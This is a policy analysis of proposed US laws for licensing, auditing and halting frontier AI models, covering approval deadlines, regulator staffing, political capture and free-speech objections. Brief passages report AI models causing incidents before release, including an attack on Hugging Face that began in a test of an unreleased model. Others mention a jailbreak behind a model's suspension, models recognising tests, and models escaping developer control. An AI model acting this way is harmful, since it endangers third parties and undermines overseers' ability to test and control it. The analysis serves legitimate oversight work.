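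### The FRONTIER Act: reports and licensed auditors

In the United States, Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, developed from a 269-page discussion draft they had released in June. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its duties increase with the developer's size, measured by total revenue and spending over the past three years.

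| Developer | Definition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model above the threshold | Publishes a report with each new model; reports critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Follows a published safety framework; hires an outside auditor each year; registers with the Commerce Department; reports regularly on risks from internal use |
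| Very large | Has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hires a licensed auditor for continuous assessment |

One clause requires a large developer to hold a current registration, much like a license, to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The registration form covers only the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and a company can register without submitting any safety evidence.

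The report on each new model must contain more, including the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and the developer may not knowingly make misleading statements in it. But the developer can publish the report at launch, and no particular result would bar the release. The developer decides under its own framework whether to deploy the model.

#### What the auditors would judge

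Licensed auditors, which the bill calls independent verification organizations, would assess whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for the model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. One way to write that test is

$$\sum_i p_i B_i > \sum_j q_j C_j$$

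where $p_i$ is the chance of benefit $B_i$ and $q_j$ is the chance of catastrophe $C_j$. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage, through routes such as a biological weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or loss of control.

This resembles Geoffrey Hinton's demand that a model do more good than harm, and it is just as hard to apply. Two competent auditors could choose different values for $q_j$ and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for assessments, and auditors would submit their methods for review when applying for a license.

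Auditors would have to report at least every six months, regardless of when models launch. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart, so an auditor could file one report before the first model existed and the next after the second had replaced it. Auditors could report more often, though. They would also have some reason to be careful, because an auditor could lose its license if a model it had verified fell short, unless it had already identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

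#### Early access under the bill

The FRONTIER Act counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to a third party for use, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Access for government testers would not count as deployment, but Project Glasswing would, because its partners used the model to defend their software. For a program like Glasswing, the developer could keep its report confidential for security reasons if it sent the report to the Commerce Department by the time access began.

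This arrangement is sensible for early access because it doesn't force a company to publish the weaknesses of a model that few people have. Its main flaw is the exception for evaluation, since a developer could call its first customers "evaluators", much as Merrell used the word "investigators" for doctors who handed out thalidomide. A regulator could guard against this by asking what the supposed evaluators were trying to find out.

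The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm. The Secretary would first have to find that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", so the burden of proof would be on the government.

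#### The July and November versions

The version introduced in July would bar states from imposing certain new duties on AI developers, including risk disclosure and third-party audits. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would leave stricter state laws in place and override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that the revised text had not yet been released.

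The revised FRONTIER Act is still not an approval law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three frontier AI bills and calls this one the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. The bill still relies on independent verification organizations for testing. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

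### The SAFE AI Act: government evaluators inside companies

The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act comes from two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Under it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

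Maloy's explanation of the bill is close to the drug-law principle. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), she argues that companies should be able to show they have "done their homework before those systems go into wide use". Under the draft, the evaluators would test a model even earlier, before the company's own staff could use it.

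Testing before internal use addresses a gap, since both Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's agents caused trouble before any customer had access. Tests alone might not have prevented either incident, but evaluators working inside the company would see what happened afterward without having to rely on the company's summary.

The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Drug regulators have no comparable power to limit how quickly companies develop better drugs. The closest parallel is the training authorization in *Certified Safe*, a 2024 plan based on aircraft certification, which would also have the government act before there is a finished product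 to test.

Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after the law passed, though the Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately. If the president signed it in March 2027, it might not require the embedded evaluators until September 2028. Until then, the government could halt a model but couldn't demand the evidence needed to judge whether it was dangerous.

### The MONITOR Act: approval before release

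Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system, and independent verification organizations would do the testing.

The MONITOR Act therefore has all three parts of a pre-market evidence requirement. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, but it would also give developers advance notice. Every developer of a covered model would know that it had to apply for a license, whereas OpenAI learned only when it showed officials its plans that the government wanted a smaller launch of GPT-5.6.

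In September, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that legislation should require independent monitors inside AI companies, calling them one of the most promising suggestions. These monitors could give an approval process much better evidence because they would see failed tests and internal incidents that a company might leave out of its application.

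Whether a licensing law protects people during early access depends on how it defines release. If release means general availability, a developer could give an unapproved model to a thousand companies. If it means any outside use, the developer would need the same evidence to give the model to 50 vetted defenders as to the whole public, unless the law had an exemption like the drug law's for investigational drugs. Without one, defenders might have to wait for a model that attackers could soon get elsewhere.

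#### A license for the company

Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would go further and license AI companies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), any AI company valued at $1 billion or more would have to get a charter from Congress and renew it every ten years. A new federal authority would approve smaller companies. Companies would also have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government test facilities, then get federal approval before releasing them.

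Jayapal models this on bank supervision, where regulators examine the whole company because its condition can change between products. The same reasoning applies to AI, since a company's security and honesty affect all its models. But some of her conditions, such as splitting AI developers from cloud companies and recognizing unions, have little to do with whether a particular model is safe.

Other members of Congress would ban some systems regardless of the evidence. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress set up a federal safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring.

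### Anthropic's draft and other emergency powers

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been privately showing to members of Congress. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only with a court order, and only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

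Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine each company and its models periodically. The company could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

This is close to the reverse of drug approval, because a model could go on sale unless the government proved that it was dangerous. The court order would have given Anthropic the hearing it lacked in June. Under the draft's standard, the Commerce Department would probably have struggled to justify suspending Fable 5, since Anthropic's own tests suggested that the jailbreak added almost nothing to what weaker models could do. Anthropic benefits from such a rule, but an imminent-harm test is a reasonable limit on the power to shut down a product that hundreds of millions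 of people use.

Imminent risk is a poor test for a new model because a regulator who has just received the model usually doesn't know whether it poses such a risk. Under this draft, that uncertainty would count in favor of release, and the periodic evaluations might not resolve it before launch.

#### Amodei's November outline

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline of a law that would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys one internally. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the outline also includes independent safety testing, government authority to block models judged unsafe, and evaluators with "employee-like access" to companies. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

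Amodei also raised the possibility of a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop an even more powerful one. Customers might get the model in the meantime, and a regulator could use evidence from their ordinary use before the developer relied on the model for its most sensitive work. But a model that was unsafe to use internally might also be unsafe to sell, so the wait could not replace testing before release.

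#### Shutdown powers

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Reps. Ted Lieu (D-Calif.) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), would apply only after something has gone wrong. Covered companies would have to be able to shut down their systems and would have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

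Lieu and Moran's bill covers a system only if its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, that would exclude almost every new model, including any model in early access. The bill also excludes incidents during red-teaming and other structured tests. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face. The bill might not have covered that attack, because it began inside a test of an unreleased model.

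A group of senators has discussed a broader power. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. It gives a company a reason to collect evidence, but the company decides how much is enough unless a regulator or court later disagrees.

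### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals had passed either house of Congress by early December.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version (H.R. 9925) | Introduced on 23 July; 11 co-sponsors from both parties; in the House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| FRONTIER Act, November version | Trahan published a summary on 19 November; no Republican lead sponsor |
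| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft; sponsors from both parties |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Introduced on 23 July; in the House Homeland Security Committee |
| National AI Charter Act | Framework published on 1 October; not introduced |
| Anthropic's draft | Shown to lawmakers; not introduced |

(Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has also proposed a SAFE AI Act. It is a separate plan for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead the testing and verification of models.)

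Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a possible floor vote in December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't become law by then will have to start again.

Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats will still need Republican votes to pass a strict law. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The Associated Press notes that Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. The need for Republican support favors the SAFE AI Act over the MONITOR Act, even though the SAFE draft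 is in some ways more demanding.

### The schemes compared

The table uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's October draft.

| Scheme | What triggers review | Who tests | Standard | If the review runs late | Early access and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Opening a service to the public | The company or a contractor, then the regulator | Published pass marks, mostly about content | Launch waits | Probably neither |
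| EU | Placing a model with systemic risk on the market | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | Risk that the developer judges acceptable | Launch goes ahead | Early access probably; internal use only partly |
| FRONTIER Act | A new model, for the developer's report; a schedule, for the auditor's | The developer, and licensed auditors at the largest companies | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Launch goes ahead | Both, through reports and audits |
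| SAFE AI Act | Internal or external deployment | Government evaluators inside the company | Government safety standards | Depends on whether a model may launch with tests unfinished | Both |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Independent verification organizations | Whatever the regulator requires for approval | Launch waits | Early access only if it counts as release |
| Anthropic's draft | Periodic evaluation | Registered evaluators, whom the company may pay | No imminent risk above set levels of harm | Launch goes ahead | The power to block covers use as well as release |

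Most of the schemes that cover internal use don't require approval, and the clearest approval scheme focuses on release. The SAFE draft comes closest to combining an approval requirement with coverage of internal use. Unlike drug law, none of the schemes has separate standards of evidence for early access and wide release.

### If the review runs late

A review period needs a rule for what happens if the agency misses its deadline. In American drug law, the 1938 Act let the product go on sale, but the 1962 amendments kept it off the market until the agency approved it. The MONITOR Act and Jayapal's framework also require affirmative approval, as China does in practice. A separate framework, which the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, reviewed in June, sets a deadline for CAISI and clears the model by default if CAISI misses it. The institute's *Democratic Governance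 of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

The EU rules, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft are more permissive than the 1938 law because they don't make developers wait for a review. The powers they give officials to block a model help only if officials already know something is wrong.

The American AI Security Act, from Reps. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, falls between the two patterns. It would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model and allow it to extend the period. Frances Kelsey delayed thalidomide in much the same way, by declaring the application incomplete to restart the clock. If the agency can keep extending the review, a developer effectively needs its approval, but if the law limits extensions, the agency will eventually have to allow the release even if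 it has been too busy to finish.

#### A regulator with enough staff on average

Suppose that developers submit $\lambda$ models a year at random times, and that one team reviews them in order of arrival. The team could finish $\mu$ reviews a year if it always had work. In the simplest model of such a queue, where review times vary widely, the chance that a decision takes longer than $T$ years is

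$$P(\text{late}) = e^{-(\mu-\lambda)T}$$

If developers submit 15 models a year and the team can review 20, it seems to have a comfortable margin. But with a 30-day deadline, $T$ is 30/365 and the formula gives

$$P(\text{late}) = e^{-(20-15)\times 30/365} \approx 0.66$$

About two thirds of the reviews miss the deadline, because some models arrive close together and one difficult review delays all those behind it. To miss the deadline only 5 percent of the time, the team would need to be able to review about 51 models a year, or finish an average review in a week instead of 18 days. A real agency could move staff around when it got busy, so these numbers are probably too pessimistic, but having slightly more capacity than work is clearly not enough.

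The default rule determines who bears the burden of delay. With clearance by default, about 10 of the 15 models each year would reach users before the team had finished its review. With affirmative approval, none would, but developers and the defenders who needed the models would wait an average of 73 days for an answer. If submissions rose to 25 a year, the approval queue would keep growing by 5 models a year.

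Clearance by default also gives developers a reason to submit when competitors do and to answer questions slowly, because they gain if the agency is busy. Affirmative approval gives them a reason to send a complete file early and to support a larger budget for the agency. It also gives them a reason to press for quick approval, and the safety record of drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadlines suggests that such pressure may be harmful.

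Embedding a government team of evaluators in each company would also shorten the queue, because the teams could work at the same time and start before the model was finished. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, and argues that at this scale government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. CAISI's earlier evaluations suggest that the government can do this work. The teams would still need staff with rare skills, and the queue would grow again if the number of labs rose quickly.

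Outside auditors can do much of the testing instead of the agency, but only after the agency licenses them. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would then have up to a year after the department licensed the first available auditor to hire one, so the assessments might not begin until about 18 months after enactment. If the department took longer to license anyone, the assessments would start later, and developers could keep releasing models in the meantime.

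## What are the main objections to an approval law, and how strong are they?

Opponents of an approval law argue that nobody can define the product or its risks well enough, that delays would do too much harm, and that the government lacks the people to do the reviews. They also warn that companies or politicians would manipulate the process, that the law would violate the First Amendment, and that many dangerous models would escape it anyway. Some of these objections apply to any approval law, and others only to a badly designed one.

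### A changing product with unknown risks

Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who led the study of drugs the FDA approved near its deadlines, has also examined whether the agency's methods suit AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) describe approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's power to veto a product based on the results. Companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers. They also try to stay on good terms with the regulator because they will need its approval for their next product.

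This works for drugs because the FDA can identify the product and its maker, knows which harms to look for, and can tell whether a trial took place. A company would also struggle to sell an unapproved drug in secret, partly because insurers pay only for products they recognize.

A molecule is easy to identify, but a model changes when somebody trains it further or gives it access to tools, and either step can make it more dangerous. The company that takes that step may not have built the model and may know much less about it than the developer does.

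*Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), an earlier draft of the same argument, points out that a legal definition can be too broad or too narrow. If the law covers too many models, reviewers give each one less attention and are more likely to miss a real danger, while a law that covers too few lets dangerous models avoid review. Models that can build other models would make the number to review even harder to predict.

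The harms are uncertain too. Doctors know what liver damage looks like, how to measure it and roughly how often a given kind of drug causes it. Carpenter illustrates the contrast with a simple model that insurers use:

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Y_i$$

Insurers estimate total harm by using past claims to predict how often incidents will happen and how much each will cost. Nobody has past claims for an AI catastrophe. In some cases experts can list the possible events but can't assign them probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, and in others they can't complete the list. Adversarial testing only partly helps, because testers try what they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell point out that stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

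Finally, the risks can spread, because a thief can use a stolen model and a rival can build a similar one. A laboratory in a country with weak rules could cause harm worldwide, so common international standards matter more for AI than for medicines.

#### Where approval could work

Carpenter and Ezell state that none of this proves approval impossible. They think it would be more feasible if a few large companies dominated the field, since a regulator could then watch all of them. Training a frontier model also takes so much computing power that data center operators may notice it, even if the developer doesn't report it. Regulators could start with lighter requirements, such as registration and incident reports, and use what they learn to decide what to test. American drug law developed this way. In 1906 the government could act only against drugs already on sale, and review before sale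 came decades later. European drug regulators were more lenient than the FDA for a long time, and they moved toward its standards rather than the other way around.

They see two main obstacles: enforcing the rules on testing and development, and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They also concede that gradual learning has a serious flaw, because a catastrophe might happen before the lessons are learned.

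Some of these conditions have improved since 2024. The Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five American frontier labs, and the break-ins of 2026 gave regulators real incidents to study. But testing has become harder because newer models are better at recognizing tests. The uncertainty doesn't favor release by default, because an official who can't estimate the chance of a disaster can't show that it is small.

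The objection is therefore very strong against a law that has an agency certify a model as safe in general. It is much weaker against a law that covers a few named harms, such as serious cyberattacks, and applies to a specific version of the model with its safeguards. Even then, the regulator would only be judging whether the developer had met a testing standard, and the public might take approval to mean more than that.

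### The cost of waiting

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in the newsletter Out of Control, argues against delay using the example of beta blockers, which treat high blood pressure. The FDA approved the first of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites expert estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. People blame officials when an approved drug causes harm, but rarely when patients die waiting for one. The essay predicts that an AI agency would have the same bias toward delay, and that this would do more harm because a general-purpose model could help with medicine, security and almost everything else.

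Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on four quantities. Suppose that releasing a model now brings a chance $p_0$ of a disaster costing $L$, and that a review lasting $d$ days would reduce the chance to $p_1$. If people lose a benefit $b$ for each day they wait, waiting pays when

$$(p_0 - p_1) \times L > b \times d$$

If delaying a model loses $20 million in benefits a day and a review takes 30 days (both figures are invented), the delay costs $600 million. To justify that cost, the review would have to cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 6 percentage points, or the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.6 points. The table shows how the required cut changes if the review takes longer, or if an early-access program delivers half of the benefit during the review.

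| Cost of the disaster | 30 days | 30 days, with half the benefit through early access | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 6 points | 3 points | 18 points |
| $100 billion | 0.6 points | 0.3 points | 1.8 points |
| $1 trillion | 0.06 points | 0.03 points | 0.18 points |

At these figures, if the chance of a $10 billion disaster is 4 percent to begin with, even a review that eliminated the risk wouldn't justify a 30-day wait. If the review removes only half of the risk, the starting chance has to be at least 12 percent to justify the wait. Opponents of delay will often be right about moderate harms, but for very large harms a small reduction in risk is enough.

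The daily benefit is also smaller than it first appears, because it is the gain over the best model people can already use, not the value of AI as a whole. Early access reduces the loss from delay further, especially if the regulator lets in the users who would gain most. Out of Control itself accepts that it is reasonable to give defenders powerful new tools early. But early users bring some risk, and a program that served nearly everyone would defeat the purpose of the review.

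Delaying a release helps only if someone uses the time. The 12-day GPT-5.6 preview produced no published findings, and at a hypothetical rate of $20 million a day, it would have cost $240 million. A law should therefore require the reviewer to state which test or repair the delay is for.

Opponents often compare AI reviews with the slowest reviews in other industries. *Out of Control* notes that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to go from discovery to registration, while AI models often last 10 to 15 months. Most of the time for a drug goes to research and trials, and the FDA's target for deciding most applications has been ten months. Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* cites aircraft, whose safety reviews take the Federal Aviation Administration five to nine years. Neither figure shows that a review of an AI model must take as long. But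 even ten months would be too slow for a product like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI followed with a successor after 75 days.

The objection about delay is decisive against a review that is open-ended or covers every model, but weak against a review of a few weeks for models that could plausibly contribute to a very large disaster, provided that vetted users have access during the review. The agency would still be biased toward caution. A legislature could reduce that bias by requiring the agency to publish an estimate of the losses from each delay, although the agency would have to rely on the developer for much of the data.

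### A regulator with too few people

CAISI would probably carry out the reviews or license the private auditors who did. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Press reports that give $10 million presumably leave out the loan. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for a minimal version of its current duties and $84 million a year to carry them out in full. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, but it prepared that request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out.

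Several people want much more funding for CAISI. Rep. Jay Obernolte, the main Republican behind the FRONTIER Act, said it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, calls for at least that much to support mandatory vetting. The figure comes partly from a draft bill that required no approval before release, so it may be too low for that. IFP's $84 million likewise pays for tests, standards and research. An approval agency would also have to write decisions that can withstand court challenges, hold hearings and inspect developers' records.

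The number of people the budget can pay for matters more than the total. IFP assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $15 million pays for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing. Embedding ten evaluators in each of five frontier labs would take 50. IFP bases its cost estimate on a salary of $195,200, near the top of the ordinary federal scale, and says senior researchers would need more, which the government can offer only through special pay rules.

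Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI has some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led language model alignment at OpenAI. But the UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. According to Transformer, OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities, and CAISI with none, in the documents they published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. That may partly reflect what the companies chose to mention.

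Intensive supervision can require a large staff. Carpenter and Ezell report that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. An AI regulator would need only a tiny fraction of that number because it would supervise a handful of companies instead of thousands, but it would still need far more than 43 people.

The approving agency would also need classified information. An evaluator who doesn't know how foreign intelligence services attack computers may misjudge how much a model would help them. Sexton argues that a government agency can obtain such information more easily than a private auditor can. But being part of the government doesn't guarantee access. According to IFP, the agency that protects America's critical infrastructure still didn't have Mythos weeks after Anthropic announced it. And when a decision relies on classified evidence, the public and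 perhaps even the developer can't check the reasoning behind it.

If a law made developers wait for approval, a larger budget would be easy to justify. Raising it from $15 million to $100 million would cost $85 million, which equals a little over four days of delay at the hypothetical rate of $20 million a day. The extra staff would pay for themselves if they shortened the year's reviews by a total of five days.

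Congress has not acted on that calculation. In June a House committee advanced Obernolte's separate bill to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that a House spending rule limited the amount in the bill to $20 million.

The current lack of capacity is a good reason to delay the start of an approval law but a poor reason never to pass one, since the cost is small for the federal government and Congress could have the law take effect once CAISI had enough qualified reviewers. The law would also have to fund supervision after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. Once a product is on sale, its maker has less reason to finish the research,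 so the regulator needs staff to insist on it.

### Capture and political pressure

A regulator is captured when it serves the companies it is supposed to control, but an approval law can help large companies even when the officials are honest. *Out of Control* argues that big firms can afford lawyers and survive a late launch, while startups and university labs often can't. If a review costs $10 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of its revenue on it, while one with $50 million spends 20 percent.

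A law could exempt small developers, as the FRONTIER Act does for most of its heavier duties. But a small company can make a dangerous model, particularly if training becomes cheaper, so the exemption would trade some safety for more competition. Basing the exemption on the model's abilities instead of the developer's size would avoid this trade-off in principle, but the regulator would have to test many more models to find the dangerous ones.

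Staffing is another route to capture. The people best able to judge frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, and many will want to return. Industry fees, like those drug companies pay for FDA reviews, would solve the budget problem but make the agency depend on a few companies. Private auditors have a more direct conflict of interest because the labs would hire them. Sexton warns that badly designed auditing could become a rubber stamp. The usual protections are to have the regulator assign the auditor, repeat a random sample of tests, and publish how often each auditor finds a problem.

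Political misuse is the more immediate worry. Castro argues that requiring government permission turns technical decisions into political ones. He suggests that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would have gone very differently if officials could easily have held up all of the company's commercial releases. Sexton supports mandatory vetting but agrees that this or a later administration could use the power for purposes other than safety.

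Events at CAISI in 2026 illustrate this worry. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026). In June the office of Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, published a letter about reports that officials had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Budd wanted the center to resume publishing where possible.

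By October the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had closer ties to the president. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. The following month, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress the center's findings. Others think these ties could bring it more influence and money.

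Supporters of a law can reply that all of this happened without one. Officials used export rules to suspend Fable 5, and Transformer reports that the decision resulted from a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, in which CAISI had little part. Sexton concludes that the government already has a standing veto in practice. A statute could make that veto more predictable by setting a standard and a deadline, requiring officials to give reasons, and letting developers appeal.

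This reply is more persuasive about open interference than about quiet obstruction. At present, an official who wants to stop a release has to make a threat or issue an order, which people can see and challenge. Under an approval law, the official could stop it by not acting on the application. To guard against this, the law would need to let developers quickly get a court to order a decision, and require staff outside the political leadership to record their recommendation before the leadership sees the application.

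An administration that wanted American companies to win an AI race could also misuse the law by ordering a model's approval over its testers' objections. The approval would then reassure customers who might otherwise have been careful. Publishing comparable test results for every company's models would make both kinds of favoritism easier to detect. The halt to CAISI's publications therefore weakens the case for an approval law more than the agency's small budget does, because Congress can increase a budget in one year but can't as easily stop a president from interfering with an agency.

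### Free speech

The First Amendment restricts laws that limit speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterward. In Near v. Minnesota (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges shut down newspapers as a public nuisance. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, it refused to stop two newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying the restraint.

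Castro considers AI models information products, closer to publishing than to medicine, and argues that the country has long rejected government approval of publications. Out of Control likewise says that a drug-style approval process for tools that generate speech sounds like an unconstitutional prior restraint.

#### Computer code in court

Several courts have ruled on whether software counts as speech. In the 1990s the government required a license to export encryption programs, and it counted posting them online as export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his encryption code, sued. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled for him and called the licensing system a prior restraint, partly because officials had so much discretion. The full court withdrew that ruling when it agreed to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before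 the court decided.

In Junger v. Daley (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code does when it runs. This second point mattered in Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), where a magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order to remove it, reasoning that the order targeted the program's ability to unlock discs, not any idea it expressed.

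A rule on dangerous functions could rely on the same reasoning. A law that requires safeguards to stop a model from breaking into a hospital's network when a user tells it to restricts an action. The developer remains free to publish its opinions, describe its methods and argue against the law. A model's weights also communicate less than Bernstein's code did, since nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers.

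The argument has limits, because a chatbot mostly produces text and its users have their own interest in receiving information. A regulator that judged a model by whether its answers were misleading, offensive or politically biased would be judging expression. China's mostly content-based test would almost certainly fail in an American court. Instructions for making a weapon are a harder case, because a law against them restricts the information people can get from a model in order to prevent what they might do with it.

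#### Who must prove the case

Another objection concerns procedure. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a system of film censorship and held that a censor who wants to ban a film must go to court promptly and prove that the ban is justified. An approval law modeled on drug regulation would instead put the burden of proof on the applicant. If judges treated a model as they treat a film, they could well strike down that requirement. Anthropic's October draft requires a court order, which would fit the Freedman ruling much better.

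Judges might instead apply Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002), a case about permits for large events in parks. The Supreme Court held that a permit system that doesn't depend on the content of speech doesn't need all the Freedman protections, but it does need clear standards and effective court review. A published threshold for hacking ability could meet the requirement for clear standards, but a secret one, like the one under the June 2026 executive order, would be hard to defend.

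None of these cases involved an AI model, so any prediction is uncertain. A narrow law would have a good chance of surviving a court challenge if it had public standards, short deadlines and quick access to a judge. A broad requirement to prove that a model is "safe" would be vulnerable, because nobody could tell in advance which of the model's answers officials might count as harmful. The legal risk is probably greatest for open weights, because publishing a file looks more like publishing a book than running a service does. But regulators also have the most reason to act before open weights are released, because no one can reverse the release.

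### Models outside the law's reach

A law governing the release of models in the United States can cover foreign developers that sell to Americans, and officials could try to block a foreign website. But they are unlikely to stop people from downloading weights published abroad. Castro compares this with attempts to restrict encryption, which burden mainstream American providers while criminals find the same tools elsewhere.

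On 16 June 2026, for example, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was switched off on the government's orders, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights, according to NIST. CAISI's later assessment may have helped defenders prepare for the model, but no American agency could have recalled it.

How much this matters depends on how long open models take to catch up with the best closed ones. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. That forecast includes closed models, so open ones might take longer. Anthropic also had an interest in stressing urgency, since it was asking partners to act quickly. The lag also varies by task, and open models may already match closed ones at tasks as easy as the exploit behind the Fable 5 suspension.

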